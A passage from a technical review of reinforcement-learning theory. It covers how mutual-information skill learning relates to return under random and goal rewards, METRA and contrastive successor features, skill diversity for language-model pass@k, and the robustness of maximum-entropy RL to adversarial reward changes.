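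Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, uses the same rewards under the name "white noise", with b set to the distribution of states in the training data. A sparser kind of reward, which gives random positive or negative amounts to a few randomly chosen states, approaches these rewards as the number of chosen states grows. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, studies agents that summarize a reward with a few features and use the summary to choose a policy. The best features are the same for Gaussian rewards, scattered sparse rewards and single random goals, but only when a strong penalty keeps the agent close to a reference policy.

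### Why mutual information limits the return from below

The proof has two steps, linked by a quantity that measures how far the skills' occupancies lie from their average:

D = Σ_z p(z) Σₛ ( ρ(s | z) − ρ̄(s) )² / b(s).

The first step shows that J is at least √D / √(2π). For any reward, the best skill earns at least as much as a given skill z, and at least as much as the average ρ̄. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the absolute difference between them. Both returns average zero over the random rewards, so only the difference remains:

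J ≥ ½ × average of | return of z − return of ρ̄ |.

This difference is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is also normal. Its variance is the inner sum in D for skill z, and the average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The inequality holds for every skill, so we can square it, average over the skills and take the square root.

The second step shows that I is at most c√D. Mutual information is also the average KL divergence from the original skill probabilities to an observer's updated probabilities after seeing a state. Ji and colleagues bound each of these divergences by ln(1 + χ²), where

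χ²(s) = Σ_z p(z) ( ρ(s | z)/ρ̄(s) − 1 )²

is the average squared relative deviation of the skills in that state. By the definition of c, the logarithm is at most c√χ²(s). Weighting this by ρ̄(s) cancels the denominator and leaves c times the root-mean-square deviation of the skills' shares of state s. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of these deviations over all states by √D.

### How loose the bound is

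For skills A and B with uniform b, the mutual information is 0.624, so the theorem guarantees an average return of at least 0.31. The two returns differ by 0.9 × (r₁ − r₂), which has a standard deviation of √4.86 = 2.20. The true average return is half the average absolute value of this difference, or 0.88, nearly three times the guaranteed amount.

The first step of the proof accounts for a factor of 2 because it compares a skill with the average of the two skills, which is half as far away as the other skill. The second step accounts for the remaining factor of 1.42, since c√D is 0.887 and the mutual information is 0.624.

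Ji and colleagues vary an environment to see when the bound is informative. From a central state, four actions each lead towards a different absorbing state. A parameter t, called commitment, sets how much extra probability the intended state receives. The bound tightens as t rises. J is proportional to t because every difference between occupancies is, but for small t the mutual information is proportional to t². With b uniform over the four destinations, J is three times the bound at t = 1 and 29 times the bound at t = 0.1.

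The bound also loosens as the number of destinations grows, even if actions always succeed. J is 2.3 times the bound with two destinations, 4.3 times with ten and 11 times with a hundred. The guarantee is therefore most useful when an agent can reliably reach a few clearly different outcomes.

### Gaussian width

The exact value of J has a geometric meaning. Subtract the average occupancy from each skill's occupancy, and divide the entry for each state by √b(s). This gives one point per skill, u_z. Multiplying each reward by √b(s) gives a list g of independent standard normal numbers, and then

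J = average over g of max over z of g·u_z.

This is the Gaussian width of the set of points. *Estimation in high dimensions* (Vershynin, 2014) explains width by imagining two parallel walls that just enclose a set. The distance between the walls is the set's width in the direction perpendicular to them, and the Gaussian width averages this distance over random directions, scaled by the length of g. That paper measures from wall to wall, which gives exactly twice J. *Gaussian Width of Convex Sets via Integral Decompositions* (Pathak and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) uses the one-sided version, which matches J.

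Return follows Gaussian width because it is linear in the occupancy. Under a given reward, only the differences between the skills' occupancies matter, and halving all the differences halves the gain from choosing. KL divergence, however, depends on ratios. In the earlier example of a rare state, the two occupancies are (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.01), and the mutual information is at most 0.0037 nats. The occupancies (0.5, 0.5) and (0.49, 0.51) also differ by 1% of the agent's time, but their mutual information is at most 0.00005 nats, more than 70 times smaller. Both pairs have the same Gaussian width, so the gain from choosing between skills is the same.

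Vershynin notes that adding all the mixtures of a set of points doesn't change its width. We can therefore measure the loss from the missing policies by comparing the width of the skills with the width of the whole reachable set. The points in the running example lie in a plane, so J is the perimeter of the shape they span divided by 2√(2π). If the shape is a segment, its perimeter is twice its length.

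| Available policies | Average return of the best one |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.880 |
| A, B and C | 0.888 |
| A, B and C′, the variant with half its time in state 3 | 0.995 |

With only A and B, the agent gets 99% of the best possible average return in the original example, but 88% if C′ replaces C. Mutual-information training finds the same two skills in both environments, and the theorem guarantees 0.31 in both. This guarantee is a lower bound on the agent's return, and it doesn't measure how much higher the return would be with a complete collection of skills.

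An agent can sometimes recover a missing policy without training it. In each state, generalized policy improvement estimates the return from taking each action and then following each skill, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Zahavy and colleagues compare this method with picking the best single skill and show that it never does worse, so Ji and colleagues' bound also applies to it. In the running example, it takes C's action whenever that is best, because nothing after the first action matters. But the agent needs to know where C's action leads, and neither of its skills ever takes that action.

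### More mutual information can mean a lower return

Since the theorem gives only a lower bound, it can't rank sets of skills. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two environments. In the first, each of two skills always leads to a different destination. In the second, each of three skills leads to its own destination with probability 23/30 (about 77%) and to each of the other two with probability 7/60. The first environment has the higher mutual information, but the second has the larger Gaussian width.

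This comparison depends on the scale of the rewards. Ji and colleagues make b uniform over the destinations in each environment separately, so the rewards have variance 2 in the first and 3 in the second. With equal variances, the first environment does slightly better. But the conclusion still holds if the three skills are slightly more accurate, reaching their own destinations 80% of the time.

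| Environment | Mutual information (nats) | J with b set separately | J with reward variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain destinations | 0.693 | 0.798 | 0.564 |
| Three destinations, 77% accurate | 0.394 | 0.953 | 0.550 |
| Three destinations, 80% accurate | 0.460 | 1.026 | 0.592 |

A third destination gives the agent another chance to find a high reward. Blurring the skills reduces that advantage only in proportion to the blur, but an observer's ability to tell the skills apart falls faster.

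The ranking can also fail within a single environment. Suppose C′ is available and the designer gives it a tenth of the probability, taken equally from A and B. The mutual information falls from 0.624 to 0.605, so training would undo the change. But the best skill's average return rises from 0.880 to 0.995, because that return depends on which skills the agent has, not on how often training samples them.

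A designer who assumes white-noise rewards could therefore maximize the average return directly. Ollivier shows how to do this for agents that compress the reward into a short list of numbers and run the policy trained for that list. The resulting objective is almost identical to that of VISR, an existing method that combines skill diversity with learned reward features. The two scale the features slightly differently.

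### Smooth rewards in continuous spaces

When states form a continuous space, such as positions in a room, skills can have arbitrarily high mutual information and still earn nearly the same return. Ji and colleagues give an example in which each of K skills moves from the start to its own target in one step and stays there. All the targets lie within ε of a common point. An observer who sees any state except the start can identify the skill, so the mutual information is γ ln K, which grows without limit as K grows. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the returns of any two skills differ by at most 2γε.

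For example, suppose 1,000 targets lie within a millimetre of one point, the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, and γ = 0.9. The mutual information is then 6.2 nats, but choosing the best skill instead of the worst gains at most 0.0018.

This doesn't contradict the bound for finite state spaces, because white-noise rewards are independent even in neighbouring states. One target could have a very high reward while another a fraction of a millimetre away has a very low one. A smooth reward can't change this abruptly. Ollivier also analyses smoother random rewards, where a reward is less likely the more it changes between consecutive states.

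In the construction, every target is close to every other, so no other policy could gain more either. The construction shows that mutual information is a poor measure of usefulness here, but not that training produced a poor set of skills. With a small change, training can do that too. Suppose the agent can reach any point in a large room and has only two equally likely labels. Two targets a millimetre apart and two targets at opposite walls both give a mutual information of γ ln 2, so the objective does not favour the distant pair, although that pair would be far more useful under most smooth rewards. The Wasserstein distance that Yang and colleagues use for skill learning would distinguish the two pairs, because it grows with the distance between the targets.

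### Rewards that favour some directions

The theorem also assumes that random rewards vary equally in every direction once each state's reward is multiplied by √b(s). Ji and colleagues extend it to rewards that vary more in some directions than in others, with the bound multiplied by the standard deviation in the direction of least variation. If the rewards don't vary in some direction, the guarantee is zero.

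The return itself can also be zero, however large the mutual information. The skills again lead to K separate targets, but all the variation in the reward lies in a direction along which the skills don't differ. For example, the reward can be the same random amount at every target. The skills are then easy to tell apart but always get the same return, so choosing between them gains nothing. As in the continuous construction, no other policy in that environment does better.

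Training does lose something in the running example if only state 3 has a reward, drawn from a standard normal distribution. A and B each spend 0.1 of their time there, so their returns are always equal and J is zero, despite a mutual information of 0.624 nats. If the agent also had C, it could run C when the reward is positive and A when it is negative, for an average return of 0.040. With C′ instead of C, the average would be 0.160. A designer who knows that only some features of the state will matter for rewards could measure the mutual information between the skill and those features, instead of the whole state.

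### Reaching goals

Many tasks require an agent to reach a particular state, so their rewards are very different from white noise. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) relates mutual information to success on such tasks. In the paper's setup, the goal is equally likely to be any of N states, and a fixed rule assigns a skill to each goal.

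They distinguish three meanings of success. With a persistent goal, the agent earns a reward every time it visits the goal, so its score is its discounted share of time there. With exact timing, it must be at the goal after exactly K steps. With an opportunity window, it must reach the goal within K steps. These definitions can require different behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent can try to jump across a river, which works 8% of the time, or take a slower route over a bridge. The best choice depends on whether speed or reliability matters more.

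For persistent goals and exact timing, average success is 1/N plus goal sensitivity, which is how much better the agent does at a goal when it pursues that goal than when it pursues one chosen at random. An agent that ignores its instructions has a success rate of 1/N, because whatever state it ends up in is the goal one time in N.

Goal sensitivity in turn limits the mutual information between the goal and the state, from both sides. If average success is x, then

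mutual information ≥ ln N − h(x) − (1 − x) ln(N − 1),

where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). In the other direction, if average success is 1/k for a whole number k, the mutual information is at most ln(N/k). High mutual information therefore guarantees some success. This second bound requires the agent to be consistent, meaning that it reaches each goal at least as often when pursuing it as when pursuing any other. An agent that assigns to each goal the skill that reaches it most often satisfies this automatically.

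The two bounds can be far apart. With 100 goals and a mutual information of ln 10 = 2.3 nats, average success can be anywhere from 10% to 64%. It is 10% if the agent has ten skills that each always lead to their own state, because the agent can then reach only those ten goals. It is 64% if the agent has a separate skill for every goal, and each skill succeeds 64% of the time and otherwise lands in a random wrong state.

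In the running example, let the goals be the three landing states. A reaches state 1 with probability 0.9, and B reaches state 2 with the same probability. Each reaches state 3 with probability 0.1, so average success is 0.633. If the agent uses A for state 3, the mutual information between goal and state is 0.573 nats, and the bounds place average success between 0.62 and 0.85. Adding C would raise average success to 0.667.

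The figure of 0.573 is lower than the 0.624 from training because the agent now uses A for two goals out of three, while training used A and B equally often. Modirshanechi and colleagues measure this skew by δ, the total-variation distance between how often the agent uses each skill for goals and equal use of all skills. They prove that the mutual information in training and in goal reaching differ by at most

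h(δ) + δ ln( N²(N − 1) ),

provided that there are no more skills than states. Equal use of the skills makes the difference zero, but the guarantee weakens quickly as δ grows. Take ten skills and 100 goals, with a mutual information of ln 10 in training. If every skill serves ten goals, average success is at least 10%. If one skill serves 15 goals and five others serve nine each, δ is 0.05 and the guaranteed success falls to about 4%. At δ = 0.2 the allowed difference is 3.3 nats, more than the mutual information itself, and no guarantee remains. Actual success may fall much less. In the running example δ is 1/6, and the formula allows a difference of 0.93 nats when the real one is 0.05.

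Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest measuring δ as a check on trained skills, since skills that no goal uses increase diversity in training but don't help afterwards. Their results also require the training objective to match the later task. Mutual information with the discounted state, the objective analysed so far, matches persistent goals. For goals with exact timing, training should use the state after K steps. If it uses the whole path instead, the skills can take completely different routes to the same final state. They then have the highest possible mutual information, but the agent does no better on these goals than if it ignored them. For opportunity windows, success alone doesn't imply high mutual information, because an agent that passes through every state within the window reaches every goal while ignoring which one it was given, so its goal sensitivity is zero. Modirshanechi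 and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the goal and a record of when the agent first visits each state is at least twice the square of the goal sensitivity. A bound in the other direction needs further assumptions.

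## What happens when skills are trained and fine-tuned in practice

Experiments on skill learning rarely measure the quantities in the theorems. For a simulated robot with continuous positions and joint angles, no one can list the vertices of the reachable set or compute its centre exactly. Researchers instead count the places an agent visits, time how long it stays at a goal, or compare how quickly it learns a new task. Their results still help show which parts of a method make skills useful and whether the theory describes those parts.

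### Rewarding distance

Once an observer can tell two skills apart, moving them further apart does not increase mutual information. The earlier pair of targets a millimetre apart had this problem. *Diversity is All You Need* tries to avoid it by rewarding random actions. Random actions would carry one skill into the states of a nearby skill, so skills that act randomly must be far apart to remain recognizable.

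*METRA* (2023) replaces mutual information with the Wasserstein dependency measure. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026), which builds on METRA, defines this measure with a function f(s, z) that can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The measure is the largest possible gap between the average of f when the state s and skill z come from the same run and its average when they are paired at random.

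In METRA, a network φ turns each state into a vector of d numbers, and each skill is also a vector z. The reward for a move from s to s′ is (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the total displacement of φ in the direction z. φ may change by at most 1 per time step, so an agent can get a large total only by reaching states many steps away.

### Is METRA a form of mutual information?

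In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that METRA's success doesn't require abandoning mutual information. They first point out that METRA's algorithm uses one penalty weight for all moves, so it limits only the average squared length of Δ. They trained METRA for 20 million steps on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and sampled 10,000 moves. The average squared length was 0.988, close to the predicted value of 1, but individual moves varied and some exceeded 1.

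Their second point concerns how METRA trains φ. A standard lower bound on the mutual information between a skill and a move is

I(S, S′; Z) ≥ average of Δ·z − average of ln( average over random z′ of exp(Δ·z′) ).

The skill vectors are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, so for a random z′, Δ·z′ has mean zero and variance |Δ|²/d. When Δ is small, the logarithm is about |Δ|²/(2d). METRA's penalty is also proportional to |Δ|², so training φ approximately maximizes this bound. For d = 2, the predicted slope of the logarithm against |Δ|² is 0.25, and Zheng and colleagues measured 0.231 in the trained network.

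The policy's reward is different because METRA keeps only the first term, Δ·z. With d = 2, a move in the direction of its skill would earn 0.76 under the full bound if its length were 1 and 2.06 if its length were 10, because the short move already reveals the skill and going further adds little evidence. Under METRA's reward, the same moves earn 1 and 10. Zheng and colleagues call the missing term "anti-exploration" and relate the remaining reward to an information bottleneck, which is the mutual information between skill and move minus the information that Δ retains about the move.

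The case for mutual information is strong for METRA's representation but weaker for its policies, because the theorems about vertices and the centre assume policies that maximize mutual information, and METRA's policies maximize a different objective.

The running example shows why the looser limit on φ matters. Suppose the skill vectors are spread evenly around a circle, and training alternates between finding the exact best φ for the current policies and finding the exact best policy for each skill vector. If φ starts by placing the three landing states at equal distances from one another, C is the best policy for the skill vectors in 22 of the circle's 360 degrees.

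In this example, if the Wasserstein objective's limit applies only on average, the best φ moves each landing state in proportion to the average skill vector of the runs that end there. Skills pointing in all directions reach state 3, so their vectors nearly cancel, which puts state 3 almost midway between the other two. C's range falls to 1.3 degrees after one round and 0.08 after two, so the averaged version loses this policy, as mutual information does. If the limit applies to every move separately, as in the strict version, φ stretches each displacement to length 1 even when the average vector is short, and C keeps a range of about 13 degrees.

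### Which parts earn the gain

Zheng and colleagues used their analysis to design a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). It trains φ directly on the mutual-information bound, with a weight of 5 on the second term, and rewards the policy with Δ·z alone. To find out which design choices matter, they changed one at a time on Ant and measured how much ground the skills covered.

| Change | Ground covered |
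|---|---|
| METRA, with the mutual-information bound in place of its own objective for φ | About the same |
| CSF, with the second term restored to the policy's reward | Training fails to discover skills |
| CSF, with any of three other formulas in place of Δ·z | Very poor |
| CSF, with a weight of 0.5 instead of 5 on the second term for φ | Much lower |

The result in the second row fits the theory poorly, because restoring that term brings the policy's objective closer to mutual information. But the experiment used one lower bound and one way of computing it, so it doesn't show that agents would fail if they could maximize mutual information exactly.

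Zheng and colleagues also compared CSF with METRA and four older skill-learning methods in six simulated environments, using ten random seeds. CSF and METRA were the two best methods in most settings and performed about equally well overall.

| Test | CSF did better | METRA did better |
|---|---|---|
| States or tasks covered | Robobin, a robot arm | Quadruped |
| Share of time at a goal, without further training | Ant | Quadruped, Humanoid, Kitchen |
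| Return of a controller that chooses among skills | Ant with several goals | Quadruped, and slightly on HalfCheetah and Humanoid |

The goal test measures how long the agent stays at the goal, so it suits the persistent goals that Modirshanechi and colleagues analyse. Zheng and colleagues preferred it to a simple success rate, which would also count an agent that reaches the goal and runs past it.

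In the controller test, a second policy learns to choose a skill every 25 steps while the skills stay frozen. This is more flexible than picking one skill for the whole run, but less flexible than the adaptation in Theorem 4.1, where the agent can change its behaviour in every state. All the methods compared pretrain skills, so the results do not measure the advantage of pretraining over training from scratch.

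### How many skills to train

In a finite environment, the theory predicts that extra labels eventually duplicate existing skills. Robot experiments don't test this directly because they measure coverage and return, not the number of distinct occupancies. But they show that the size of the skill space is hard to choose. Zheng and colleagues found that coverage depends strongly on the dimension of z, more so for CSF than for METRA. Their METRA settings ranged from 2 dimensions on Ant and Humanoid to 24 in Kitchen, while CSF used 8 on Humanoid and 4 in Kitchen.

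One reason is that every skill is trained for a reward of the form Δ·z. If φ has d dimensions, at most d of these rewards are independent, and each skill is trained on a combination of them. A continuous range of labels adds more combinations but no more independent rewards.

Yang and colleagues extend their theory to training that doesn't reach the maximum. Their argument for preferring collections with a higher LSEPIN, the score of the least distinctive skill, still applies if the collections have a skill in common, have the same average occupancy, and have all their skills equally far from that average. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly, so in practice the argument is only a guide to choosing an objective.

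### Skills as a way to learn features

A skill learner can also be useful because of what φ learns about the environment, even if its skills omit the best policy. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, study when CSF recovers the true state from observations such as camera images. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

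φ(o′) − φ(o) = A(s′ − s),

where o and o′ are the observations of states s and s′, and A is a fixed matrix. A robot could then learn features from images that track its position, up to a linear transformation. If A is invertible, any reward that is linear in the true state is also linear in the features, apart from a constant.

The proof requires the skills to span every direction of the state space. It also assumes that every change of state has length 1, and that the changes under each skill cluster around that skill's vector in a particular bell-shaped pattern. Across all skills, the changes must be spread evenly over the sphere. Training must also reach the global optimum. Reizinger and colleagues support the clustering and even-spread assumptions with histograms from Zheng and colleagues, but this support is indirect because the histograms show changes in the learned features, not in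 the true state.

Another assumption is that an ideal observer can identify the skill with certainty from one change of state. Taken literally, this conflicts with the bell-shaped pattern, which gives every change some probability under every skill. Reizinger and colleagues also offer a weaker definition of diversity that avoids the conflict, because it only requires different skills to produce different distributions.

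The paper reports that the features recovered the true state well in simulated control environments, from both state readings and images. It also proves that a policy with the highest possible action entropy is not diverse, because it ignores the skill label. This is a reason to avoid too large a bonus for random actions, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one like that in *Diversity is All You Need*, which still lets the policy's actions depend on the label.

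These results concern a benefit that the 2021 theorems leave out, because their model has no representation to learn.

### Fine-tuning a single pretrained policy

A direct test of Theorem 4.1 would start some agents at the centre and others elsewhere, then compare their adaptation costs under the reward that is worst for each. Fine-tuning a single skill, as is usual, doesn't make this comparison. *Efficient Task Adaptation by Mixing Discovered Skills* compares several ways of fine-tuning, finds that they use the skills inefficiently, and proposes mixing skills instead. Mixing is closer to the theorem's setup, which also starts from a mixture.

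Schneider and colleagues compare two ways to pretrain a single policy in a gridworld. The "capacity-achieving" policy chooses actions in each square so that the next square gives as much information as possible about the action. If the environment has no randomness, this policy is a random walk in which every available next square is equally likely. The "capacity-maximizing" policy seeks out squares with high empowerment, which here is the logarithm of the number of squares the agent can reach within a given number of steps.

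Each policy was fine-tuned separately for every possible goal with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Both learned faster than an agent without pretraining, and the capacity-maximizing policy learned fastest.

This result supports pretraining in general, but it doesn't test the minimax claim, so it isn't evidence against the theorem. Schneider and colleagues treat the capacity-achieving policy as the optimal start from the 2021 paper, but the two differ. The theorem's centre maximizes information about whole policies from the discounted occupancy, while the capacity-achieving policy considers one action at a time. In the two rooms, the capacity-achieving policy stays or switches with equal probability, which gives an occupancy of (0.55, 0.45) and a worst adaptation cost of 0.598. The centre is (0.589, 0.411), with a worst adaptation cost of 0.529. The gridworld experiment also averages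 over goals instead of finding the worst reward, and REINFORCE doesn't take the theorem's idealized step.

Schneider and colleagues then tried several horizons for empowerment. Pretrained agents consistently learned faster than agents without pretraining, but the benefit was smaller when the horizon was too short or too long. At 32 steps, almost every square has the same empowerment because the agent can reach nearly the whole grid. To avoid choosing one horizon, the researchers summed the empowerment at all horizons, with a weight of 0.95ᵏ for k extra steps. This sum worked well without retuning.

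The benefit of pretraining varied with the fine-tuning algorithm. It was largest for REINFORCE and a simple actor-critic method, which also learns to estimate future returns. PPO, a more advanced method, showed no clear improvement. DQN, which learns the value of each action, improved somewhat. Schneider and colleagues suggest that pretraining stabilizes learning, which would help less if an algorithm already reduces noise. However, PPO and DQN also received images that showed the goal and trained on randomly chosen goals, while the simpler methods received the agent's position and trained on one goal at a time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the setup.

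### Different answers from a language model

When a program can check an answer, as with unit tests or a numerical solution, a language model can make several attempts and needs only one to be correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Training a model to get single answers right can make its attempts nearly identical, so extra attempts add little.

In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply mutual-information skill learning to this problem. They put a strategy number z at the start of the prompt and reward the model when its answer is more probable with that number than it is on average across all the numbers. After training, the model gives one answer per number. This is the agent from the previous section that tries each skill and keeps the best, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

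The gain comes from the strategies having different success rates on the same problem. Suppose the original model solves a problem half the time, so two independent attempts give a pass@2 of 0.75. If one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, the average is still one half, but trying each once raises pass@2 to 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. On another problem, the second strategy might be the better one.

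Shah and colleagues prove bounds on this gain in terms of the mutual information I between strategy and answer. Let G be the share of the original model's failures at k attempts that the strategies remove. Then

1 − exp( −kη²I² / (2φ(k)²) ) ≤ G ≤ 1 − exp( −kI / (4(1 − u)²) ),

where φ(k) = k ln k / (k − 1) and u is the success rate of the best strategy. The proof assumes that the strategies together average out to the original model. It also assumes that each strategy's success rate differs from the original by at least η times the total-variation distance between their answers.

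The upper bound implies that a large gain requires enough mutual information. The lower bound guarantees a gain only if different answers also have different chances of being right. With five attempts and the largest possible mutual information, ln 5, it guarantees G of at least 33% if η = 0.5, but only 1.6% if η = 0.1. If strategies change only the wording, η is zero and the bound guarantees no gain. Shah and colleagues observed that differences between tokens, the word fragments a model produces, often reflected formatting or paraphrase.

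Models were trained on 2,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and five strategies were tested on 500 others. The table gives the percentage-point change in pass@5 from the original model.

| Training reward | Qwen 2.5–7B | Llama 3.1–8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +3.8 | +2.8 |
| Mutual information | +5.2 | +0.8 |
| Both | +7.0 | +3.6 |
| Mutual information, with a penalty for leaving the original model | +4.0 | +2.4 |

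Adding mutual information to the correctness reward raised Qwen's score by 3.2 points (16 of the 500 problems) and Llama's by 0.8 points (four problems). The gain for Llama is too small to rely on, especially since Shah and colleagues tried several settings and reported only runs in which training succeeded. For a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, training on correctness alone raised pass@5 by 5.2 points, but adding mutual information left it 9.8 points below the original model's score.

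The second row is the closest to reward-free pretraining, because the model got no feedback on which answers were correct. Qwen still improved by more than it did with the correctness reward alone. But on programming problems, models trained with mutual information did no better than those trained without it, and Llama fell well below its original score. Using more than five strategies gave no significant improvement, which fits the theoretical point that adding labels need not produce more useful skills.

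A smaller experiment tests more carefully where the gain comes from. A tiny transformer receives three digits and must combine two of them with one arithmetic operation to make the third.

| Training | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.313 | 0.665 |
| Correctness | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| Correctness and mutual information | 0.390 | 0.897 |
| Correctness and a small penalty for leaving the original model | 0.908 | 0.940 |

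When the model was rewarded only for correctness, its five attempts became identical. Adding mutual information made the strategies specialize in different operations, which raised pass@5 by 10 points but halved the success rate of a single attempt. The KL penalty in the last row did better on both measures, and adding mutual information to it lowered pass@5. When Shah and colleagues started with a weaker model, the best mutual-information setting raised pass@5 by about 3 points on average, even with the penalty in place. Much of the apparent gain from skills in this task therefore came from keeping the model's answers from becoming identical, which a KL penalty can do without skills.

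## Why maximum-entropy reinforcement learning withstands changed rewards

In the arithmetic task at the end of the last section, a KL penalty kept a language model's answers varied without any skills. Such penalties are part of another approach to uncertain rewards, in which the designer trains one policy on a specified reward and adds a bonus for staying partly random. If the actual reward differs from the specified one, the policy still has a guaranteed return, provided the difference stays within certain limits.

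The best-known method of this kind is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL). It maximizes

J(π) = expected sum over t of [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α × H( π(· | sₜ) ) ],

where H is the entropy of the action probabilities and α, the temperature, sets the weight of the bonus. Rewards now depend on the action as well as the state, and an episode lasts T steps without discounting. The temperature is 1 until we vary it.

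### An adversary who sees the policy

Researchers had long suspected that MaxEnt RL copes well with changed conditions. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) set out to prove this and identify which changes it can withstand. In their robust problem, the agent commits to a policy π, and an adversary who has seen π replaces the reward r with another reward r̃ from a permitted set. The agent's objective is to maximize its return under the worst permitted r̃.

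A random policy has an advantage against an adversary who changes the rewards. If a policy always takes the same action, the adversary only needs to lower the reward for that action, just as an opponent in rock-paper-scissors can easily beat a player who always chooses rock.

The permitted set, or robust set, depends on the cost of an alteration. In a state s, the cost is

c(s) = ln Σₐ exp( r(s, a) − r̃(s, a) ).

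This is the log-sum-exp of the reductions in reward. Since log-sum-exp is a softened maximum, its value depends mostly on the largest reduction, and raising the reward for other actions lowers it only slightly. The robust set contains every r̃ for which the expected total of this value, over the states that π visits, is at most a limit ε.

The reward theorem (also numbered 4.1, like the minimax theorem for skills) states that for some positive ε, the lowest return in this set equals the MaxEnt objective:

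min over r̃ in the robust set of E[ Σₜ r̃(sₜ, aₜ) ] = J(π).

This holds for every policy that gives each action nonzero probability, so MaxEnt RL finds the policy with the best worst case by maximizing J.

### From entropy to log-sum-exp

The proof uses the identity that paired KL divergence with log-sum-exp in the proof about skills, now with a uniform starting distribution. In one state, write Δ(a) for the reduction r(a) − r̃(a), and let q(a) be proportional to exp(Δ(a)). The identity becomes

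ln Σₐ exp(Δ(a)) = Σₐ π(a) Δ(a) + H(π) + KL(π ‖ q).

The left-hand side is the cost of the alteration, and the first term on the right is the return that the policy loses. The KL divergence is never negative, so the loss is at most the cost minus the entropy. Adding this up over the visited states gives

return under r̃ ≥ return under r + total entropy − ε = J(π) − ε.

The adversary reaches this bound by making q equal to π in every state, which requires Δ = ln π plus a constant. With no budget to spend, the constant is zero and the worst reward is

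r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − ln π(a | s).

The rarer an action is under the policy, the more its reward rises.

The guaranteed return is therefore J(π) − ε, so the published equality holds only at ε = 0. The published proof replaces the constraint with a penalty of weight 1, which gives the right altered reward but omits the constant −ε from the guaranteed return. It also shows only that ε is at least zero, although the theorem states that ε is positive. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, state the result with the −ε term, following earlier work on state-entropy regularization.

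The problem doesn't arise in the first version of the theorem. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) proved that version in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, alongside a result about regret over hidden goals. The adversary has no budget and may choose any reward of the form r − ln q, where q is a policy. The return is then J(π) plus the average of KL(π ‖ q) over the visited states, so the adversary minimizes it by choosing q = π. In the version with a budget, these are the rewards that count as exactly zero against the budget in every state.

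### How the robust set depends on the policy

In the 2021 version, reward changes in a state count against the budget in proportion to how often the policy is expected to visit that state. Lowering all the rewards in a state by 1 uses 0.1 units of the budget if the policy visits the state once every ten episodes, but 1 unit if it visits once every episode. Each policy therefore has its own robust set, and the adversary can make large changes in states the policy rarely visits.

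This makes it awkward to compare policies, because their guarantees cover different rewards. We can avoid the problem with a fixed set, by requiring the cost to be at most ε/T in every state, whether or not the agent goes there. Eysenbach and Levine use this smaller set in their examples and describe it as a weaker adversary. However, it still contains the reward r − ln π − ε/T, which lowers the return to J(π) − ε, so the weaker adversary can reduce the return by as much as the stronger one.

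### A bandit with two arms

In a two-armed bandit, an agent chooses once between two actions, called arms. Eysenbach and Levine use rewards of 2 and 1. The best MaxEnt policy chooses each arm with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which gives probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Its return is 1.731 and its entropy is 0.582, so the objective, their sum, is 2.313.

| Policy | Return under (2, 1) | Entropy | Guaranteed return at ε = 0 |
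|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first arm | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 |
| MaxEnt policy, (0.731, 0.269) | 1.731 | 0.582 | 2.313 |
| Both arms equally often | 1.500 | 0.693 | 2.193 |
| Always the second arm | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

Against the MaxEnt policy, the adversary's worst-case reward is 2 − ln 0.731 for the first arm and 1 − ln 0.269 for the second. Both equal 2.313, so the agent has no reason to prefer either arm. If the agent always chose the first arm, the adversary would leave that arm's reward at 2 and raise only the reward of the second arm, which the agent never uses.

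The guaranteed return of 2.313 can exceed 2, the best possible return under the original reward, because at ε = 0 the adversary must raise the reward for every action. The exponentials of the reductions may add up to at most 1, so each exponential is below 1 and each reduction is negative. The original reward isn't in the set, because leaving both arms unchanged would require ε to be at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The MaxEnt policy earns only 1.731 under the original reward, well below the guarantee.

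Eysenbach and Levine accept this consequence and state that MaxEnt RL is not robust for the reward it was trained on. To get a guarantee for a particular reward, they recommend training on a more pessimistic one.

### What a budget buys

With a larger budget, the adversary may lower some rewards, but the set has an unusual shape. In another example from the same paper, the action is a number between −10 and 10, and the agent loses the squared distance between its action and a target. The adversary moves the target by d and also halves the weight of the penalty. With continuous actions, the sum in the cost becomes an integral, and the cost of this change is very nearly

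d² + ½ ln(2π) = d² + 0.92,

if the targets are well inside the range. The published formula has an additional ln 20, which does not belong there because the integral over actions already accounts for the range. Moving the target by 1 therefore costs about 1.9.

Halving the penalty keeps the measured size of the change small enough for a useful guarantee. Suppose the original target is 0 and the adversary moves it by 1 but keeps the penalty at full weight. At one end of the range, the reward then falls by 21, and the measured size of the change rises to 20.3. The guaranteed return falls by the same 20.3, so a guarantee that covers this modest change would be of little use. A designer therefore can't assume that the robust set contains every reward that looks similar to the original.

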